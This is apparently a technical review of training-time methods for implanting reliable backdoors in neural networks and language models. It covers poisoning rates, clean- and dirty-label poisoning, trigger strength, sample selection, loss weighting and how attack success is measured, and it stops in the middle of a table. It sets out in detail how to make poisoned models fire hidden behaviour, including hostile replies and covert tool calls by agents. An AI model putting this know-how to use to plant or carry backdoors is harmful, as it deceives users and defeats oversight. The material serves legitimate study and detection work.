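# Training-time methods for implanting reliable backdoors in neural networks

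## What is a backdoor, and how is its reliability measured?

In machine learning, a backdoor is a behaviour that a network has been trained to produce only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a patch in the corner of an image, a particular word or a whole concept. The network behaves normally until it receives an input with the trigger, then produces the label, text or action that whoever planted the backdoor chose, called the target behaviour. The usual way to plant a backdoor is to add poisoned examples to the training data. These examples help link the trigger to the target behaviour. For language models, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens the result to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The backdoor is an unusual pattern in the model's parameters, not a separate malicious program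 in the model file.

One backdoor may fire on almost every input with the trigger and another on half of them, and some also fire on inputs without it. Much of this difference in reliability comes from how training combines the poisoned examples with the ordinary ones.

A neural network is a function $f_\theta$ with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. Training uses inputs $x$ paired with their correct outputs $y$, and a loss $L$, which grows as the network's output moves away from the correct one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small step against the gradient, then repeats this with the next batch of examples, thousands of times. Using even an accidental feature, such as a bright pixel, lowers the loss if it predicts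 the label, so training does not distinguish such features from the ones the designers care about.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave one of the first demonstrations in *BadNets* (2017). They started with a small standard network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied some of its training images at random, added a single bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a wrong label, such as 5 for an image of a 1. Then they trained the network again on the originals and the copies together. They repeated this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on ordinary test images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of images with the bright pixel did not receive the false label. In a harder version, the pixel was meant to make the network read every digit as the next one up. This failed on 0.56%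 of images with the pixel, and the error rate on ordinary images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of the network without the backdoor.

An attacker who could choose the architecture could build this backdoor from three networks: one to classify the digit, one to detect the trigger pixel, and one to select between their outputs. The user normally fixes the architecture, but Gu and colleagues showed that training on poisoned data can find parameters that do all three jobs within the user's single network. In the first layer, they found filters that seemed to serve only to recognise the trigger.

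The researchers then backdoored a network that classifies traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified more than 90% of the stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In the digit experiment, the researchers checked that the corner pixel was always dark in ordinary images, so the trigger was unambiguous. In some runs, the training did not converge until they changed the step size and the batch size, which someone who only supplies data cannot do.

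### The basic objective

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training problem as a sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\;+\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D_{\text{poison}}} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\tilde y\big)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is an input with the trigger and $\tilde y$ is the output that the training data pairs with it. The sum is the ordinary training loss, split in two to show the poisoned part separately. A victim who unknowingly trains on poisoned data minimises this same sum.

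The split does show what sets the balance between the two parts. Let $\alpha$ be the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned, and let $\bar L_{\text{clean}}$ and $\bar L_{\text{poison}}$ be the average losses on the two kinds of example. Dividing the sum by the number of examples gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bar L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,\bar L_{\text{poison}}.$$

With 1% of the data poisoned, the average poisoned loss counts for one ninety-ninth as much as the average clean loss. Someone who writes the training code can instead choose a loss weight $\lambda$ and minimise $\bar L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\bar L_{\text{poison}}$. Ordinary training is the special case $\lambda=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the poisoned fraction of the data. They can also add an auxiliary objective, a further loss term that rewards a property the other two don't directly reward, such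 as a certain pattern in the network's internal activity.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

The digit experiment used dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned examples carry wrong labels. In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct. In the notation of *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026), where $y$ is the true label, $y_t$ the target label and $\tilde y$ the label on the poisoned example, dirty-label poisoning typically sets $\tilde y=y_t$, while clean-label poisoning keeps $\tilde y=y$.

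To plant a backdoor with correct labels, an attacker who wants the network to classify triggered images as 5s puts the trigger on training images that really are 5s. The network may then learn to treat the trigger as a sign of a 5, and classify a 7 as a 5 when the trigger appears on it. This is harder to achieve than with wrong labels, because the network can classify those training images correctly by recognising a 5 in the usual way and has less reason to rely on the trigger. The advantage is that correct labels are less likely to look suspicious to a person inspecting the data. Guo and colleagues point out that wrong labels are easy to spot and tend to escape notice only when there are very few of them.

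The terms come from classification but also apply to text, where the "label" is the reply the model is trained to give. For example, an ordinary request paired with an absurd or hostile answer is a dirty-label example.

### Who controls the training

A data-only attacker can alter only training examples and perhaps their labels. Corallo and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, a malicious data provider who changes a fraction of the samples, knows nothing of the victim's architecture, and has no influence on training. They consider this realistic wherever an organisation outsources the collection, annotation or curation of its data. Guo and colleagues describe a looser variant, in which the attacker publishes poisoned samples on the internet and waits for somebody to collect them. That attacker may know which loss and settings the victim uses, but cannot choose them.

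An attacker who controls training chooses the loss and the training procedure as well as the data. Only this attacker can set loss weights or add auxiliary objectives. An attacker who controls only the data can crudely imitate a loss weight by supplying more poisoned examples or repeating the same ones, but this raises the poisoning rate and the chance that someone notices. They cannot add a new term to the loss function. Even strong results from methods that change the loss therefore have little bearing on the risk from, say, a few poisoned web pages.

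An attacker could plausibly control training in two situations that Gu and colleagues describe. In the first, a user without enough computing power sends a trainer the data and a description of the network and receives the trained parameters. In their model, the user accepts the network if it reaches an agreed accuracy on a private set of test examples. The trainer never sees this set, but a backdoored network can still pass because the set contains no triggers. In the second, the user downloads a network that a stranger has already trained and adapts it to a new task.

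The second arrangement has since become routine. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight language model, meaning one whose parameters anyone may download. The attacker chooses both the data and the optimisation procedure, then publishes the resulting checkpoint, the file of trained parameters. The attacker cannot control who uses the checkpoint or in what software, so the backdoor has to work under conditions that the attacker could not test. This is a large part of why reliability matters to attackers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses two ways to make coding agents run an attacker's code: poisoned datasets, which suit an attacker who controls only the data, and poisoned checkpoints, which suit one who controls the whole training process.

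*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, notes that signatures, hashes and lineage records improve transparency but do not establish that a model behaves safely. For example, a valid signature on a backdoored checkpoint proves only that the file is the one its publisher released.

### Why researchers plant backdoors on purpose

Many of the people who train backdoored networks are researchers, and only a minority are attackers. The researchers want a model organism, which is a model with a known flaw that they can study or use to test a detector. The term comes from biology, where laboratories keep fruit flies for similar reasons. Because these researchers control the training, they can use any method that requires such control.

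They also need the backdoor to be reliable. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) tested which components of a fine-tuned model carry out a backdoor by switching components off and checking whether the target behaviour vanished. If the behaviour had appeared only occasionally before the intervention, its absence afterwards would prove little, so their procedure gives no verdict on a model that does not show the behaviour often enough beforehand.

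An older use is marking ownership: a developer trains a model to give a distinctive reply to a secret trigger, and can later query a suspicious model to see whether it descends from theirs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, trace the idea to work from 2018 and test it alongside three other uses, in which the trigger switches on refusals of harmful requests, a style of writing, or privileged answers for authorised users. They put the trigger in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message, and trained four language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 200 ordinary and 200 triggered examples for each use. They used the weighted objective above, with a factor $\lambda$ on the triggered part.

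In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and use, the behaviour appeared every time the trigger was present. The two exceptions were both for Gemma-2-9B, at 94% for style and 82% for access control. (The paper's text gives an overall average of 97%, but the figures in its table average about 98.5%.) Without the trigger, the behaviour appeared in under 2% of cases on average, and in 4% at worst. Whether 82% is good enough depends on the purpose. An owner who wants to identify a stolen model can query it several times, but an access system that fails to recognise a valid credential on almost one request in five is broken. Training all four behaviours into the same model also sharply lowered Gemma's access-control rate, so a backdoor that works alone may be less reliable when combined with others.

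### The measures

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs on which the target behaviour appears. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears anyway. If $\tau(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added and $t$ the target behaviour, then

$$\text{ASR}=\Pr\big[f_\theta(\tau(x))=t\big],\qquad \text{false activation rate}=\Pr\big[f_\theta(x)=t\big].$$

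For a classifier, both counts should leave out inputs whose correct label is already $t$. The two rates should be read together, because a network that labelled every image a 5 would have an ASR of 100% but no backdoor, since the trigger would make no difference.

When a model writes text or takes actions, researchers have to define what counts as the backdoor behaviour. Syros and colleagues count a triggered run as a success only if the software around the model accepts the output as a valid action. Masiak and colleagues look for a fixed phrase within the first 40 tokens (word fragments) of the output. The same model could score quite differently under these two rules, so a gap of a few points between papers may come from the scoring rather than the backdoor.

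Clean performance is how well the model does its ordinary task on inputs without the trigger. Researchers usually report it as an average, which can hide a larger drop in a single class. In the traffic-sign experiment, the network with a picture of a bomb as its trigger had an average accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for the honest network. On genuine speed-limit signs, the target class, accuracy fell further, from 88.3% to 76.3%.

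The choice of test also affects whether damage to a model's general ability can be detected. Li and colleagues report that their backdoors leave general ability intact, and one of their tests asks whether one sentence follows from another. Every model scored 0.50 on it with every backdoor, which is what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. A test cannot show damage when scores are already at chance. On a sentiment test, where scores were high enough to drop, Qwen2.5-7B scored from 0.72 to 0.86 depending on the backdoor.

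Papers compute the poisoning rate in different ways. Adding 500 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones gives a rate of 4.76% as a share of the whole dataset, or 5% relative to the clean set. Corallo and colleagues replace clean examples with poisoned ones, so the total stays fixed and the two figures are the same. For clean-label poisoning, the share within the target class is often more informative. In a dataset with ten equal-sized classes, a poisoning rate of 1% means that a tenth of the target class carries the trigger.

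The poisoning rate alone does not predict success either. Gu and colleagues reported that their digit backdoor worked with 10% of the data poisoned. Guo and colleagues describe a face-recognition experiment in which a backdoor triggered by black-framed glasses exceeded a 90% attack success rate with about 0.01% of the data poisoned.

### One attempt or several

A language model normally samples its output from a range of likely ones, so the same triggered prompt may produce the target behaviour on one attempt and not on the next. Some evaluations therefore report Pass@k, the share of prompts for which at least one of $k$ samples shows the behaviour. The measure comes from tests of code-writing models, where a programmer can discard failed attempts.

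Pass@k is never lower than the single-sample rate and can be far above it. If each sample independently shows the behaviour with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ fail is $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A backdoor that works on a single attempt with probability $p=0.3$ has a $1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97$ chance of working at least once in $k=10$ independent attempts. A score that counts only the best of ten attempts therefore makes the backdoor look nearly perfect, even though it fails 70% of the time.

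The formula assumes that $p$ is the same for every prompt, which it seldom is. A backdoor that fires with probability 0.6 on half of the prompts and never on the other half also has a single-sample rate of 0.3, but its Pass@10 is only about 0.50, because more attempts don't help on prompts where it never fires. Reporting both figures therefore helps distinguish a backdoor that is erratic on every prompt from one that works only on some. The single-sample rate is the better measure if the trigger will appear only once, and Pass@k is better if someone can try again.

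### Seventy-five backdoored models

Masiak and colleagues trained 75 model organisms that show what these measures can establish in practice. They fine-tuned three small language models (Gemma-2-2B and two versions of Qwen2.5) in 15 configurations, with five random seeds each. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, and their own variant, TopKLoRA, in which only a few of the added components are active at each token.

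Every prompt began with one of two tags. The model was meant to answer normally after the clean tag and to repeat a short hostile sentence ten times after the trigger tag. The training set held 10,000 instructions with the clean tag and their proper answers, plus 500 poisoned examples. Each poisoned example reused an instruction from the clean set with the trigger tag and the hostile reply, so the two inputs differed only in their tag. Training went through all 10,500 examples three times.

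The researchers had required an ASR of at least 90% and a false activation rate of at most 0.5%, and all 75 organisms met both thresholds. On 1,000 new prompts with the trigger tag, each organism produced the hostile reply at least 94% of the time. On 1,000 new prompts with the clean tag, 59 organisms never produced it, and the other 16 produced it at most five times each.

An ASR of 94% on 1,000 prompts is a fairly firm number, with a margin of sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points either way. The zeros are softer than they look. If the true false activation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent prompts is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The largest $p$ that still leaves this chance at 5% solves

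$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003.$$

If a model has no false activations in 1,000 prompts, its true false-activation rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. When a test finds no failures, this upper bound is approximately three divided by the number of prompts. A model with a 0.3% rate would produce about 3,000 unprompted hostile replies in a million requests. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would require about 30,000 prompts without a failure. For the organisms with five false activations in 1,000 prompts, the true rate could be as high as roughly 1%, at the same confidence level.

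The false activations were also concentrated in certain organisms. Of the 33 across all 75 organisms, 20 came from the five that combined the smallest Qwen model with ordinary LoRA on a single layer. Some prompts caused false activations in more than one organism, and one that asked what feeling a sentence evoked did so in all five of these. Most of the prompts that caused false activations asked the model to transform a given text, by classifying it, tidying up code or deciphering a message. The rate a user would see therefore depends on what the user asks for, and a test set with few such prompts would underestimate it.

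"Without the trigger" also has a narrow meaning here, which is that the prompt contains the clean tag. The reported figures do not cover prompts with no tag, as most real prompts would be, or prompts with a tag that resembles the trigger. The task was also easy, with a fixed string as the trigger, a single fixed reply as the target, and a matched clean example for every poisoned one. Masiak and colleagues name the simple tag as a limitation and leave triggers that depend on meaning to later work.

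## Why does ordinary poisoned training sometimes fail?

Ordinary poisoned training seldom fails when plenty of the data is poisoned. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers simple classifiers trained on small images of digits and clothing, with 5% to 20% of the data poisoned. The attack success rate never fell below 96.7%. Even logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, reached 98.6% on the digits with 5% poisoned. Failures start when there are few poisoned examples, the trigger is faint, or something else in the input already predicts the label.

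### How training builds a trigger detector

A poisoned image might show a 1 with the trigger added and the label 5. Its shape suggests a 1, which contradicts the label, and the trigger is the only feature it shares with the other poisoned images. Relying on the trigger is therefore the easiest way for the network to lower its loss on all of them. Researchers call a feature that predicts labels in this unintended way a shortcut.

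The gradient shows how strongly each example pushes the network towards the shortcut. A classifier usually computes a score $z$ for every label, converts the scores to probabilities, and incurs the loss $L=-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability it gives to the label in the data. The gradient for that label's score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=-(1-p_y).$$

With cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient on its label's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. An example with p = 0.01 therefore has a gradient 99 times as large as one with p = 0.99. A mislabelled image starts with a low p, and its gradient stays large until the network learns some way to predict its label. An attacker who controls only the data cannot set a loss weight, so the large gradient has to come from the examples themselves.

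*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives an exact analysis of a single artificial neuron that can adapt its feature to the data. Poisoned training turns the neuron into a trigger detector. At low poisoning rates, the detector's effect on a triggered input is proportional to $\alpha A^4$, where $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate and $A$ is the distance by which the trigger shifts the input, so halving the shift divides the effect by sixteen. In one worked case, the adaptive neuron passed an attack success rate of 50% at about a tenth of the poisoning rate that a linear model needed, and both kept a clean accuracy of about 93%.

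Larger networks tend to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) bases a defence on this, collecting the training examples with the lowest loss, many of which are poisoned. Some clean examples have equally low losses, so no fixed cut-off separates the two groups perfectly.

### When the label already has an explanation

Clean-label poisoning, in which poisoned images keep their correct labels, removes most of the training pressure to learn the trigger. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) tested it in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes. About 75 mislabeled images with a small pattern in one corner were enough to implant a very effective backdoor. When the same pattern was put only on images that belonged to the target class, even 1,250 of them, a quarter of the class,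 raised the attack success rate (ASR) above 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

Once the network recognises images of the target class by their ordinary features, the probability $p_y$ it assigns to their label is close to 1, and they contribute very little gradient whether or not they contain the trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes the problem as the trigger having to compete with those ordinary features, which appear in thousands of clean images.

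Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the poisoned images must be hard to classify without the trigger. They tried two ways of making the images harder to classify while keeping them recognisable to people. One used an image generator to blend each image slightly towards another class, and the other changed its pixels slightly to raise the loss of a separately trained classifier. When they altered 75 images in the second way, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the target classes.

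They also checked the explanation directly by measuring the loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed throughout training. This loss stayed high even though the network classified ordinary test images well, so the network was relying heavily on the trigger for the poisoned images.

Making the poisoned images harder to classify is not enough by itself, though. When the researchers added random noise to them, a little noise usually raised the ASR and a lot lowered it. Heavy noise leaves no clear features to compete with the trigger, so the network can learn to follow the trigger only when such features are missing, which is of little use on a sharp test photograph. A poisoned image works better when it contains features of a wrong class, because the network then has to learn to follow the trigger despite them. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this is why the pixel changes worked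 better than the generator, whose images were blurry.

The network can also learn to rely too heavily on the trigger. When every training image in the target class carried the trigger, the network misclassified all images of that class that lacked it. The backdoor stays hidden only if some of the class's training images remain clean.

Clean-label poisoning with otherwise unaltered images sometimes works. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put a patch on a random 5% of one CIFAR-10 class and obtained an ASR of 31% with ResNet18 and 63% with VGG19, both standard networks. Poisoning 20% of the class raised ResNet18's ASR to 78%. They tried only one target class on this dataset, and the earlier experiment showed that the choice of class matters.

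### Faint triggers and the direction of the shift

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analyse the dirty-label case with two classes. In their model, the trigger is a fixed shift added to the input, and every poisoned example receives the same target label. Let $R_{\text{mix}}$ be the trained model's average error on new data drawn from the poisoned mixture, measured against the best possible predictor for that mixture. Let $h$ be the largest share, in either class, of clean inputs that lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from their class average, measured along the trigger's direction. For a loss such as the absolute error, and a trigger that is long enough, their upper bounds on the errors for clean and triggered inputs reduce to

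$$R_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{R_{\text{mix}}+Ch}{1-\alpha},\qquad R_{\text{trig}}\le\frac{R_{\text{mix}}+Ch}{\alpha},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Suppose that 1% of the data is poisoned, $h$ is negligible and the error on the mixture is 0.002. The error on clean inputs is then at most about 0.002, but the error on triggered inputs could be as high as 0.2. A model can do very well on its training mixture and still have a poor backdoor, because triggered inputs make up so little of the average. Raising the poisoning rate tightens the second bound and loosens the first.

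The term $h$ measures how much the triggered data overlap with the clean data. Where they overlap, the training set gives similar inputs two different labels, and no model can fit both. A longer trigger reduces the overlap. For a given length, the best direction is the one in which clean data vary least, because a small shift in that direction takes the input outside the normal range. If clean data do not vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small shift along it can succeed. The corner pixel in Gu and colleagues' digit experiment is an example, because it was dark in every clean image.

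Wang and colleagues checked the prediction on two clouds of points in a plane, with 100 training points and a poisoning rate of 20%. Over 20 repetitions, the error on triggered points was lowest when the shift was perpendicular to the line between the cloud centres, the direction in which the clouds were narrow. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a patch of varying brightness. Raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30, out of 255, increased the accuracy on triggered images from 87% to 99%.

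More examples can partly make up for a faint trigger. When Tsipras and colleagues reduced the contrast of their corner pattern, 75 altered images no longer produced a working backdoor, but 300 did. They also tested the full-contrast pattern on networks trained with the faint one, and its ASR was nearly 100% wherever the faint pattern's ASR was above 20%. A network with a low ASR for a faint trigger can therefore still have learned to detect it, and a stronger version of the same trigger would activate the backdoor.

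The victim's training code can also weaken a trigger that was clear in the data. Many image pipelines randomly crop and flip each picture, which made the single-corner pattern almost useless. When the pattern was placed in all four corners, cropping and flipping could not hide it, and the same processing raised the attack success rate. Tsipras and colleagues conjecture that the cropped and flipped pictures were harder to classify by their ordinary features, which encouraged the network to use the trigger.

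The theory assumes that the model learns the poisoned mixture about as well as it would learn clean data, so it does not cover cases where the model never learns the trigger. It also assumes that the poisoning rate stays fixed as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues do not settle when a backdoor can succeed as the rate shrinks towards zero. This question matters for an attacker who plants a few documents in a language model's very large training set.

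### The rate or the number?

A backdoor attack can fail almost completely when too few training examples are poisoned. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a dirty-label patch on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. The attack success rate was 0.9% with 27 poisoned images, 1.7% with 54, 63% with 108 and 89% with 432. When the trigger was meant to shift every class to the next one, the rate was only 0.9% with 108 images and 76% with 432, so the more complicated behaviour needed more examples.

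The dataset in these runs had a fixed size, so the number and the proportion of poisoned examples rose together. To separate their effects, researchers have to vary the amount of clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) did this by training language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the text and trained three models for each combination, for 72 models in all. The poison was meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger.

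The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, about a twentieth of that share, for the largest. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They also fitted a formula in which the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Under this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about five to the number needed. However, the formula puts the 80% mark at 30 to 40 poisoned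 examples, well below the observed range, so it is more useful for showing how slowly the number grows than for estimating its exact value.

A simplified calculation shows why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than the poisoning rate. Suppose a parameter multiplies a feature that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The parameter's gradient is also multiplied by the feature, so clean examples contribute nothing to it. Only the poisoned examples change the parameter, once each per pass through the data, however many clean examples there are. In a real network, the trigger shares parameters with ordinary features, so clean examples do have some effect. The argument also applies poorly to clean-label poisoning, where additional clean images of the target class strengthen the features that compete with the trigger.

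The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affects how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs. In the GPT-3.5 experiments with 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold reduced the number needed for an attack success rate of 80% from 90 to 20. In a separate experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, training needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and a batch with many poisoned examples uses them all in one step.

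The figure of 250 is therefore specific to their setup. Gibberish is easy to learn, and the researchers measured how improbable the text became on average, which does not show how often the backdoor fired. They also mostly increased model size and data together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset some of the dilution. However, the runs with half and double the data suggest that dilution alone has little effect on the smaller models. The researchers did not show that these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

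Other behaviours need far more poisoned data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that made an agent issue hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. This again suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed is more than ten times as large as in the language-switching experiment.

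*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a 100-billion-token dataset, 0.1% of which was poisoned. That share is hundreds of times the one used for the largest model in the gibberish experiment. Right after this first stage of training, the backdoor fired in at least one of 32 attempts on 0.2% of prompts. After later stages, it did so on 20% to 24%. A model may not yet be able to carry out an agent's actions after only the first stage, which would explain some of the increase. The figures come from a single training run, and the rate for a single attempt could be much lower.

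### Which examples carry the backdoor

Two poisoned sets of the same size can give very different results. Zhu and colleagues trained a stand-in for the victim's network and used it to search repeatedly for the images that are hardest to fit once they carry the trigger and the target label. They then trained a different network on the selected images and compared the result with that from randomly chosen images. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the ASR over three runs. The second trigger is a whole picture faintly overlaid on the image.

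| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned images per non-target class | Random choice | Learned selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 3 | 0.9% ± 0.1 | 0.8% ± 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 12 | 62.6% ± 5.2 | 76.4% ± 5.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 1 | 8.1% ± 2.3 | 18.0% ± 2.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Patch | 1 | 4.9% ± 6.2 | 5.2% ± 3.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Overlay | 1 | 66.7% ± 0.5 | 82.8% ± 2.5 |

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, learned selection more than doubled the ASR, a large gain compared with the spread, but the backdoor still failed on more than four fifths of triggered images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has two hundred classes, selection produced no measurable gain with the same patch. The spread across the three runs with random choice was larger than the mean, so one run must have done far better than the other two. With the overlay on the same dataset, selection raised the ASR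 by 16 points. Selection helps most when the trigger and the number of examples are already enough for training to partly implant the backdoor, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it adds little when there are very few examples.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) found in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* that an image's value for poisoning also depends on how it interacts with the trigger. Their selection method raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87.1% to 92.3% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

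The choice of images can matter more in clean-label poisoning. In the threat that Nguyen and colleagues study, a supplier controls the images of one class and sees no others. They used a ready-made image network to find the images that least resembled the rest of the class, and put the trigger on those. With a patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 class, the ASR in ResNet18 rose from 31% to between 86% and 90%, depending on the network used to choose the images. In another test, with 25 poisoned images and a specially optimised trigger, the average ASR was 13% for easy images, 56% for random ones and 90% for hard ones. However, choosing hard images does not make every trigger effective. On a dataset of traffic signs, the patch's ASR rose only from 5.7% to 10.4% at best.

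*Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the opposite for dirty-label poisoning, with better results from typical images, those close to the centre of their class. The two findings are consistent if what matters is how poorly an image's ordinary features support its label. When a typical cat is labelled as a dog, its features are strong evidence against the label, and the trigger has to outweigh them. When a typical dog is labelled as a dog, the network can classify it without the trigger, but it may rely on the trigger somewhat if the dog looks unusual.

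The choice of which images to poison can also make a backdoor work better on some classes than on others. Wei and colleagues found that an earlier selection method took many images from some classes and few from others when the trigger was very faint. On ImageNet-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 1% of the data poisoned, that method had an overall ASR of 49.5%, but the ASR for several classes was below 30%. Wei and colleagues instead took the same number of images from each class, choosing those they estimated would help the backdoor most. This raised the overall ASR to 57.5%, with every class above 50%.

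## What does giving poisoned examples more weight do?

An attacker who controls training can strengthen a backdoor without adding poisoned examples, by multiplying the loss on each one by a weight $w$. With a poisoning rate of $\alpha$, the training loss becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bar L_{\text{clean}}+w\alpha\,\bar L_{\text{poison}},$$

and the poisoned examples hold this share of the total weight:

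$$s=\frac{w\alpha}{w\alpha+1-\alpha}.$$

If 1% of the training examples are poisoned, they account for 1% of the total weight when each has a weight of 1, 9% at a weight of 10, 50% at 100 and 91% at 1,000. Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 less than doubles the poisoned share but cuts the clean share from 50% to 9%, so very large weights risk harming the model's ordinary performance for a fairly small gain.

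An example's gradient shrinks in proportion to $1-p$ as the network's probability $p$ for its label rises, so a poisoned example's share of the gradient can differ from its share of the weight. With a weight of 1,000 and $p=0.999$, a poisoned example contributes only as much gradient as an unweighted example that the network gets completely wrong. The extra weight matters most before the network fits the poisoned examples.

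### Weights and copies

If $w$ is a whole number, including $w$ copies of each poisoned example in the dataset gives the same total loss as weighting each one by $w$. In a dataset of 30,000 examples, 300 of them poisoned, a weight of 100 is equivalent to having 30,000 poisoned copies alongside 29,700 clean examples. An attacker who controls only the data can therefore imitate a weight by duplicating examples, though routine deduplication would undo the effect.

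Weighting poisoned examples and copying them have different effects when training uses batches. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random batch of 96 examples has a $0.99^{96}\approx 38\%$ chance of containing no poisoned example. With a weight of 100, a single poisoned example makes up 51% of its batch's total weight, but the next batch may contain none. With 100 copies of each poisoned example, about half of every batch is poisoned, and one pass through the data takes almost twice as many steps. Souly and colleagues suggested that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. If so, copying should work better than an equal weight, because weighting makes the steps on poisoned data larger but not more frequent.

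Giving poisoned examples more weight also raises the total weight to $w\alpha+1-\alpha$, which is about 11 when $w$ is 1,000. Unless the code divides by this total, plain gradient descent takes larger steps, so an experiment that varies $w$ also varies the effective learning rate. Some common optimisers, such as Adam, rescale their steps and largely cancel this effect.

### A dog as the trigger

The clearest published test of weights on a backdoor comes from Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*. They study models that take an image and produce text about it. In their Concept-Thresholding Poisoning, the trigger is something that already appears in the picture, such as a dog, and the attacker leaves the images unaltered. (A second attack in the same paper works on the model's internal concepts.)

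A small classifier, attached to the model's own image encoder, scores each training image from 0 to 1 for how strongly it shows the concept. The attacker sets a threshold so that 1% of the images score above it, then inserts a fixed phrase into the captions of those images. All other images keep their ordinary captions. The training loss, as printed, is

$$L=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\ell\;+\;\gamma\,\frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{\tilde D}\ell,$$

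where $D$ is the clean set, $\tilde D$ the poisoned set, $\ell$ the average loss per token of a caption, and $\gamma$ the weight.

The researchers tested four weights on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, using the 30,000 image-caption pairs of the Flickr8k dataset. They started from a copy already fine-tuned to caption this dataset's images, and updated only the connector, a small network that passes the image encoder's output to the language model. The table gives their results and the poisoned examples' share of the total weight under two interpretations of the loss. CIDEr measures how closely the captions match ones that people wrote, and the model without a backdoor scored 104.8.

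| Weight | Poisoned share, weight applied to each example | Poisoned share, printed formula | ASR | CIDEr on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 0% | 93.5 |
| 10 | 9% | 91% | 33% | 62.7 |
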